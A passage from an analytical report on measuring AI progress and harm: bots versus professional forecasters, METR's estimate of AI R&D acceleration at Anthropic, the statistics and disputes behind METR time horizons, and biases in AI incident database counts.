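| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots had nearly caught up with the professionals in the first result after the initial four seasons, although extending the trend from those seasons would have put them further behind. The early scores are probably weak evidence of whether the bots were getting worse, because the questions change every season and the bots' score also depends on how well the professionals do.

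The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), and so was the improvement since spring (p = 0.784). The evidence therefore supports a large change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 but gives almost no indication of the direction of any change since then.

The results took months to publish. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results on 2 September 2026, after the summer season's questions had run from May to August. Until then, the latest figure in the series was the 20-point gap from the second quarter of 2025. The summer results followed on 1 December.

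Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he still thinks this was probably true at the time, but now considers AI close to human performance. Both statements can be right because they refer to different dates.

The result also depends on which bots are in the team. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Professionals also took the top four places on the individual leaderboard, and six of the top ten. The claim that AI forecasts as well as professionals is therefore about right for a team of the best bots, but not for bots in general.

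These scores also measure more than the model. An AI forecaster is usually a frontier model inside a scaffold that takes it through a long research process, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Improving the scaffold can raise the score without a new model.

### METR's assessment of progress inside Anthropic

Outsiders rarely get systematic evidence about unreleased models. The fullest example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how fast the company's models are improving. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models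 About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Anthropic gave it free use of its models, but METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased ones.

METR dated unreleased models by when each became available to most Anthropic employees, which keeps the delay between internal use and release out of the timeline. It measured capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

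Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. Based on this and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and gradable results.

| Analysis | Estimated speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
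| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Values that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Changing these can bring the estimate down to 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty about the acceleration, as in the examples where analysts treated their chosen model as certain. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is wider and draws on evidence beyond the index, but it is a judgement whose coverage no one can check.

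The estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic technical report to 1.9, which Mowshowitz attributes to the inclusion of newer, unreleased models. He writes that with public models alone, someone could argue that there was one jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in the rate. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also relatively slow, which makes the later acceleration look larger.

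METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic employees did not agree on how much of it was due to AI.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where redactions affected them.

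The public figures support some acceleration. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that the hidden case for it is stronger, which is possible, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. A reader who wants to narrow the range of 1.1 to 2.9 has to rely mainly on METR's judgement.

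News reports also changed the target quantity. An Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said Anthropic was "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and its baseline was an average over 19 months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) keeps the restriction to well-specified tasks and adds that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

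Confusing employees' productivity with the pace of AI progress would cause a much larger error. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, models would not improve 12 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for training runs and many experiments lead nowhere.

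If METR's central estimate is right, a three-month-old score now misses as much of Anthropic's progress on the index as a six-month-old score did in 2024 or most of 2025. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models most relevant to AI research were both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

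## How uncertain METR's time horizons are

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely quoted measure of AI progress. The 95% interval around a model's horizon typically runs from about half to about twice the estimate, and it is much wider for the strongest models of 2026. The growth rate of horizons is better established than any one model's horizon, but researchers disagree about whether that rate is increasing.

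### From test runs to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

To measure a task's length, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt it, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

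An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope b is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. With a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives a 77% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 23% on 16-hour tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families of similar tasks do not dominate the fit.

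The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. The log-odds of an 80% chance are 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h / 2^(1.39/b). When the slope b is 0.6, this is about a fifth of the 50% horizon h.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

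METR computes the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. Drawing whole families matters because a model tends to do similarly well on all the tasks in one family, so the suite's 228 tasks provide less independent information than 228 unrelated tasks would.

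### What the interval covers

The interval shows how much the estimate would vary if METR had built a different set of tasks of the same kind. In its January revision, METR (2026) put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480, and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. An earlier estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, and Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, wrote for METR that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

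In a research note METR published in March 2026, Alex Barry also considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The interval accounts for that source but not for errors in the human times or the choice of curve. Barry tried several other analyses on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest measured horizon.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12.0 hours |
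| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | 8.4 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5.3 hours |

Counting every short task as solved lowers the horizon by a quarter, even though it can only improve the model's record. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve much shallower, and it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

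The private-task result depends on very few tasks. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on RE-Bench, a public set of five machine learning research problems. It succeeded on four of them 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate.

Errors in the human times matter most for the longest tasks. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Many of the longest recorded times are therefore probably too high. A model gets too much credit for solving a task recorded as 16 hours if it really takes 8.

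To estimate the effect, Barry added random error to the times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This estimate is rough, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Each change in the table, made alone, produces an estimate inside that interval, but the last combination produces one at its lower end. With two of Barry's other curves, the same combination falls slightly below the interval. The interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it, which gives a misleading impression of where the doubts about the method lie.

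Other corrections would raise the estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Kwa leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length.

The same analysis found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%, presumably because independent errors partly cancel. But if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by about as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Bootstrapping cannot reveal such an error, because every resampled set of tasks contains it.

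### When a model solves most of the longest tasks

Suppose that the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours and a model solves 80% of them. Its 50% horizon is above 16 hours, where the suite has no tasks, so the estimate depends on how steeply the fitted success curve falls. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, they go from 1.39 to zero in 2.3 doublings, which puts the horizon at about 79 hours. If they fall by 0.9, they reach zero in 1.5 doublings, and the horizon is about 47 hours.

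The 80% success rate is also uncertain. If the suite has 20 tasks of this length, 80% means 16 solved tasks, with a standard error of about two tasks.

| 16-hour tasks solved | Horizon with slope 0.6 | Horizon with slope 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 43 hours | 31 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 79 hours | 47 hours |
| 18 of 20 | 203 hours | 87 hours |

Ordinary luck and a disagreement about the slope can therefore put the estimated time horizon anywhere from 31 to about 200 hours. Such a disagreement is realistic, since Barry's results for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.4 if each model has its own slope and about 0.6 if all models share one.

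Longer tasks would narrow the range. On 64-hour tasks, this model would succeed 55% of the time with the shallower slope and 40% with the steeper one. But it would take about 45 such tasks for the gap between those rates to equal two standard errors. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of them.

METR reached this limit in early 2026. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added a horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Readers can safely conclude from a higher figure on that suite only that the horizon is more than 16 hours.

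Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, although ratings had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest models.

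Adding longer tasks lets METR measure longer time horizons, but those tasks are the most expensive to time, so a larger share of the task lengths may be estimated rather than measured.

### Why comparisons are firmer than levels

All models attempt the same tasks, so their estimated horizons share many errors. If METR's tasks were too easy for AI, every estimate would be too long, but the ratio between two estimates could still be right.

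Suppose two models' time horizons each have an interval that extends a factor of 2 either way. If the errors were independent, the interval for the ratio of the horizons would extend a factor of 2.7 either way. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would extend a factor of 1.55, and a model with twice the horizon of the other would be clearly ahead even though their published intervals overlap.

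Kwa says the errors in comparisons are only "a bit smaller", which suggests a correlation below 0.8. Kwa also sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

Some errors affect one model more than another, so they do not cancel. When the public tasks were removed, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, while most other models' changed by 5–10%. Much of its apparent lead therefore came from the RE-Bench tasks. METR also ran five models on the same tasks with its old and new testing software. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon was 35% shorter and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 34% longer. Some of these differences are probably due to chance.

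A single new model is thus weak evidence about the pace of progress. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its measured horizon was a little more than twice as long. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 1.5. The measured growth exceeded that by a factor of roughly 1.5, which is within the range of noise even with a correlation of 0.8.

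In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, she raised this to over 100 hours. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, and she also relied on examples outside METR's suite, such as agents that wrote a working compiler.

### Seven months or four

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. It left the estimated doubling time for the full period unchanged but shortened the estimate for recent years. The table gives METR's estimates in days, with 95% intervals in brackets where METR published them.

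| Models released since | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

These trends are based on few models. METR had old estimates for 33 models, 17 of which were the best available when they came out. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 on the new suite, including 11 of those 17. The 196-day figure for the new suite also uses the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The 89-day figure is based on at most 12 models.

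The fall in doubling time from 165 to 131 days came more from revised estimates for existing models than from new models. METR lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. The gap between the later version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 grew from 5.1 doublings on the old task suite to 6.5 on the new one, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which slightly changes the quantity being estimated.

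The new estimate for that version of GPT-4 is 3.6 minutes, which is also just outside its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The two suites share most of their tasks, so the old interval should easily have contained the new estimate if only chance were involved.

The statistical mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also made growth look slightly faster than it was. METR's fitting procedure had penalised steep slopes, which made strong models' 50% horizons too long and weak models' too short. The January doubling times predate the correction. It lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, so it probably lengthens the 131-day estimate by only about 5%.

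The choice of starting date matters much more. Depending on that date, the estimated doubling time is 196, 131 or 89 days, which means horizons grow 3.6-fold, 7-fold or 17-fold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, estimates growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of spending on computing power. An analyst who picks the starting date after seeing the chart will tend to pick one that makes the change look sharp.

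On the old task suite, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 overlapped widely with the interval since 2019. On the new suite, the interval since 2023 ends at 161 days, just below the old suite's lower limit of 162 days since 2019. Changing the tasks therefore made the evidence for faster growth after 2023 much stronger.

Some of the fast growth in time horizons after GPT-4 came out in 2023 may also come from measuring them by task length. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models and estimated how hard AI finds tasks of each length. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in the period after GPT-4. This does not explain why growth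 stayed fast beyond one hour, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

Errors in the overall level of the horizons hardly affect the trend. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon were too long by a factor of 2.3, then at 131 days per doubling the frontier would reach any given horizon about five months later than the chart suggests.

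An error that grows with task length is more serious. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the long tasks have no measured human completion times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, which implies a doubling every 102 days. If the long tasks took half as long as METR estimated, the later figure would be 6 hours and the doubling time 141 days. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

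### Exponential or faster?

The shape of the trend matters even more for forecasts than the current doubling time. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's results. One was exponential, two allowed growth to speed up and one levelled off. All four fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The table shows three of the forecasts for when the 50% horizon will reach one month and 125 years of work, with 95% intervals in brackets.

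| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches either threshold. Each interval is calculated as if its curve had the correct shape, so none includes the uncertainty about the shape. Moss also treated the human times as exact and acknowledges that this makes the intervals too narrow.

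METR bases its case for an exponential on an earlier comparison, in which an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date) for models released between 2019 and March 2025. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and small changes in the data would change the predicted ceiling enormously.

A METR researcher replied to Moss that the four shapes should be easier to tell apart with data back to 2019. The researcher guessed that the exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full period best. Moss then added the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. The older data also introduced a bend that no single smooth curve followed closely.

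The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. METR's comparison rules out straight-line growth and an imminent explosion, but it did not test mild acceleration. Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential. Kwa accepts that growth may eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, but warns that there is little data on how fast this would happen. In one well-known forecasting model, different assumptions about this shift move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

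### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, and that half the tasks of that length are easier by 2 units of log-odds and half are harder by 2. The model then has a 97% chance on the easy ones and 35% on the hard ones, for an average of 66%. For the model to have an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task, the tasks would have to be about 3.4 times shorter, if its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. At 50%, the easy and hard tasks balance, so the spread in difficulty doesn't change the 50% horizon.

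METR's researchers replied that their method already accounts for most of this. They fit the curve to all tasks of each length, hard and easy, so variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figure describes a task of average difficulty, but was not convinced that it describes a randomly chosen one.

Estimates of the 80% horizon still differ widely. For the newest model in Moss's first analysis, METR's estimate was 42 minutes. Moss's model gave 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and about 5 minutes for a random one. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also for random tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. One likely reason the two models disagree is that Moss's counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The claim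 that METR overstates the horizon tenfold is therefore poorly supported, but the 80% horizon is clearly much less certain than it appears from the published value.

Another criticism compares METR's figures with work inside AI companies. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure these long horizons, which are extrapolated from another index. The figures also measure different things, since METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while company work depends on context and is often hard to judge.

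METR itself found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, so a large gap between kinds of work is consistent with its results. Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading the chart as a measure of how much office work AI can do, but weaker evidence that METR mismeasured its own tasks. Naam also reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. That slower growth would matter more for the trend if it continued beyond a few months at one company.

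### How few tasks decide the newest results

During 2025, the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and the old suite had only 14 tasks of that length. *How to game the METR plot* argues that nobody should draw large conclusions from so few tasks. If an estimate used only these 14, solving one more would raise a model's horizon by about 40%, assuming the fitted curve has a slope of 0.6. The actual effect is smaller because the full curve is also fitted to shorter and longer tasks.

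A handful of tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range. There were only about six of those, mostly cybersecurity contests. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training its models for such contests for safety reasons. It adds that a company could raise its score by training on the topics of the tasks, which METR has published, even without intending to game the chart.

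The essay also claims that the logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically, since the author could reproduce the trend from each model's overall score alone. In response, a METR researcher replaced the logistic with a deliberately crude curve and still found an exponential trend. The researcher thinks the trend arises because task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' overall scores rise at a steady rate.

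This reply supports the curve, but the trend still depends on the mix of tasks. A commenter noted that GPT-5 scored about 70% overall and Opus 4.5 about 75%, and that this five-point difference doubled the horizon. Kwa agreed that the number and choice of tasks are among the main limitations. The criticism applies far more to one year's results than to the whole trend, because the trend covers task lengths that differ by a factor of roughly 10,000, and no plausible error in 14 tasks could create that much growth.

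### Telling an acceleration from noise

Suppose each model's horizon scatters around the true trend by a typical factor of 1.5, independently of the others, and the true doubling time is 131 days. With 11 models spread evenly over 1,000 days, the estimated doubling time has a 95% interval of about 114 to 154 days. With five models over one year, the interval is about 85 to 280 days.

One year's results therefore cannot establish that the pace has changed by the amounts people usually debate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. All three fit inside the interval for a single year.

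Measuring more models would help, but only if METR tests old and new ones on the same tasks. Otherwise a change in the task suite can look like a change in how fast time horizons are growing, as it did in January. The most useful step after any revision of the suite is to rerun enough older models to see how much the new tasks alone change the trend. METR could also draw one set of tasks for all the models at each step of the bootstrap, which would give confidence intervals for the ratios between their horizons.

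The long tasks need measured human times, or at least a check on whether experts' estimates drift as tasks get longer. Without that, a faster trend at long time horizons could come from experts overestimating how long the tasks take. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is a partial check because it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not rely on human times, but the result covers only one company.

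Forecasts made in advance would prevent analysts from choosing a convenient starting date. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon and compares a constant doubling time of 131 days with one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

| Months later | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 hours | 32 hours | 1.0 |
| 12 | 83 hours | 103 hours | 1.2 |
| 18 | 217 hours | 422 hours | 1.9 |
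| 24 | 571 hours | 2,550 hours | 4.5 |

For the first year, the two forecasts are too close to tell apart using a measurement with a factor-of-2 interval. After two years, an evaluator could easily tell them apart, but only with tasks that take a person hundreds or thousands of hours. Cotra doubts that time horizon is a meaningful measure for tasks that long, because people usually split such projects into smaller tasks and share them out.

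## Counting AI incidents while reporting itself is changing

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of reported harms and near-harms, recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Actual harm from AI may have grown by more or less than this 55% rise in recorded incidents, because the chance that a harm gets recorded can also change.

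### Four ways to double a count

A raw count mixes how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to observe and report it, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out. Splitting the last of these in two gives

entries = use × harm per use × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported and admitted.

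Suppose people use an AI service 10 million times a year and one use in 10,000 causes harm. Somebody notices half of the 1,000 harms. The press reports a fifth of those 500, and all 100 reports then enter the database.

| What changes | Uses | Harms | Noticed | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 million | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Use doubles | 20 million | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Each use becomes twice as risky | 10 million | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
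| People notice every harm | 10 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reporting and admission double | 10 million | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Use quadruples and risk per use halves | 40 million | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

The count doubles in every row after the first, but the number of harms stays the same in two of those rows, and AI becomes safer to use in the last one. A 19% increase in each of the four factors would also double the count. Assuming the chances of noticing and reporting harm stayed the same in 2025, 55% more entries would mean 22% less harm per use if use doubled, and 29% more if use grew by 20%.

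Entries also vary in how much harm they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, presumably because three of them summarised many cases. One of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the number of cases at least 5,000-fold, but much of the increase in cases may come from OpenAI publishing an estimate.

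### How two databases find and date incidents

Human editors at the AIID review submitted news reports, court filings and other public documents, and attach all reports about one event to a single entry. The rules are in the database's handbook, Atherton and McGregor (2026), *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. Editors date an entry to the day of the harm if they can establish it. Otherwise they use, in order of preference, the date of the first known harm in a series, a lawsuit or investigation, the first public report, or the main source's publication.

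Some incidents have no clear date. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it is unclear when the algorithm's harm began or ended. Editors also had to decide whether to count this as one incident or one per family.

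The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident (it caused harm), a hazard (it could have caused harm) or neither. The system runs daily on events from one to four days earlier, so its dates follow the news coverage rather than the harm. Articles that appear after those four days are likely to be counted as a separate event, so one long-running story can add several entries.

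The monitor recorded an average of 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, nearly as many as the AIID recorded in all of 2025. The monthly count peaked at 435 in January.

The OECD adopted the language models in November 2024. Its *Event Registry data* describes the earlier method, which included a score for how negative the first five sentences of each article sounded. The OECD has been reclassifying its older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, comparisons between counts from before and after November 2024 will partly reflect the change of method.

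### Late entries keep changing past years

The AIID dates entries by when the harm occurred, so its counts for past years keep growing. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, publishes a list of new entries every three months. His *AI Incident Roundup* of November 2025 covers 101 entries, and the next covers 108. Judging by the entry numbers, there were 109 for February to April 2026. The roundup for May to July 2026 covers 148.

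Many of those 148 describe events from earlier years. Of the first 122 on the list, 47 are dated before 2026, including 37 from 2025. The AI Index warns that its past totals keep changing, which suggests that it counts by incident date. If so, these 37 alone raise the 2025 total from 362 to 399, a 10% increase.

The previous edition of the AI Index also gave 233 for 2024, so 362 and 233 are both first counts, made about equally long after each year ended. If editors worked at the same speed in both years, comparing these counts is fairer than comparing the updated 399 with the old 233. The latter would show a rise of 71%, about a quarter of which would come from giving 2025 more time to collect late entries.

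The rise from 109 to 148 entries also partly reflects editorial choices about where to search. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around the country's election prompted him to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harms occurred.

If incidents were independent events, the 95% interval for the 2024–2025 increase, allowing only for chance, would be about 32% to 83%. The count therefore supports the claims that the AIID's editors found substantially more incidents for 2025 and that at least several hundred reported events met their criteria. The interval doesn't account for changes in how incidents are noticed, reported or edited, so it is not a range for the growth in harm.

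### What press attention does to the count

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check incident counts against mandatory reports, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's (AIID) entries on autonomous vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and shifting one by up to six months never raised it above 0.20.

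The two series differ in scope as well as in reporting, since the AIID's entries include some from outside California and some about Teslas, which had a human supervising. Even so, one episode shows that press attention can rise while collisions fall. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in California's records fell to almost zero, but the AIID's count was slightly higher in the following six months than in the six before, as press coverage surged.

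Over the longer term, changes in attention could raise or lower the share of AI incidents that are reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that growing interest in AI produces more reports, while individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The second effect is probably much larger, according to the paper, in which case the AIID would understate the growth in harm. In aviation, by contrast, news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as such accidents became rarer, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026).

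The OECD has tried dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related news events. A conference talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reported that this share was stable while the number of incidents rose, and according to the OECD's website, the share has fallen. This is good evidence that incidents have not come to dominate AI news, but weak evidence about safety, because the volume of AI news depends on both how much people use AI and how much journalists write about it.

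Counts can also influence news coverage. In early 2026, an AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, *The Guardian* reported four days later that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Such stories may prompt victims to come forward and reporters to look for more cases, which would raise the next count.

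Some harms rarely make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, points out that gradual harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot seldom produce an event that anyone could report. As with the vaccine surveys, adding more entries from the same newspapers would not correct this omission.

### A delay correction and how it breaks

Suppose a database holds 90 incidents for the latest quarter. For earlier quarters, editors had added 60% of the eventual entries by the same stage. Dividing by that share, as in the chain ladder method, gives an estimate of 90 / 0.6 = 150. If each incident independently had a 60% chance of being in the database already, the 95% interval runs from about 130 to 170.

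In every row of the next table, the same number of harms occurred and the analyst still assumes 60%.

| What changed this quarter | Entries so far | Corrected estimate | Eventual entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 150 | 150 |
| More editors, so 80% are already in | 120 | 200 | 150 |
| Fewer editors, so 40% are already in | 60 | 100 | 150 |
| A wider definition admits a fifth more events | 108 | 180 | 180 |
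| A new legal duty adds 50 prompt reports | 140 | 233 | 200 |

In three of the five rows, the usual interval misses the eventual number of entries. With the wider definition, the corrected count equals that number exactly, but an analyst who compares it with the previous quarter's 150 will see 20% growth that did not happen.

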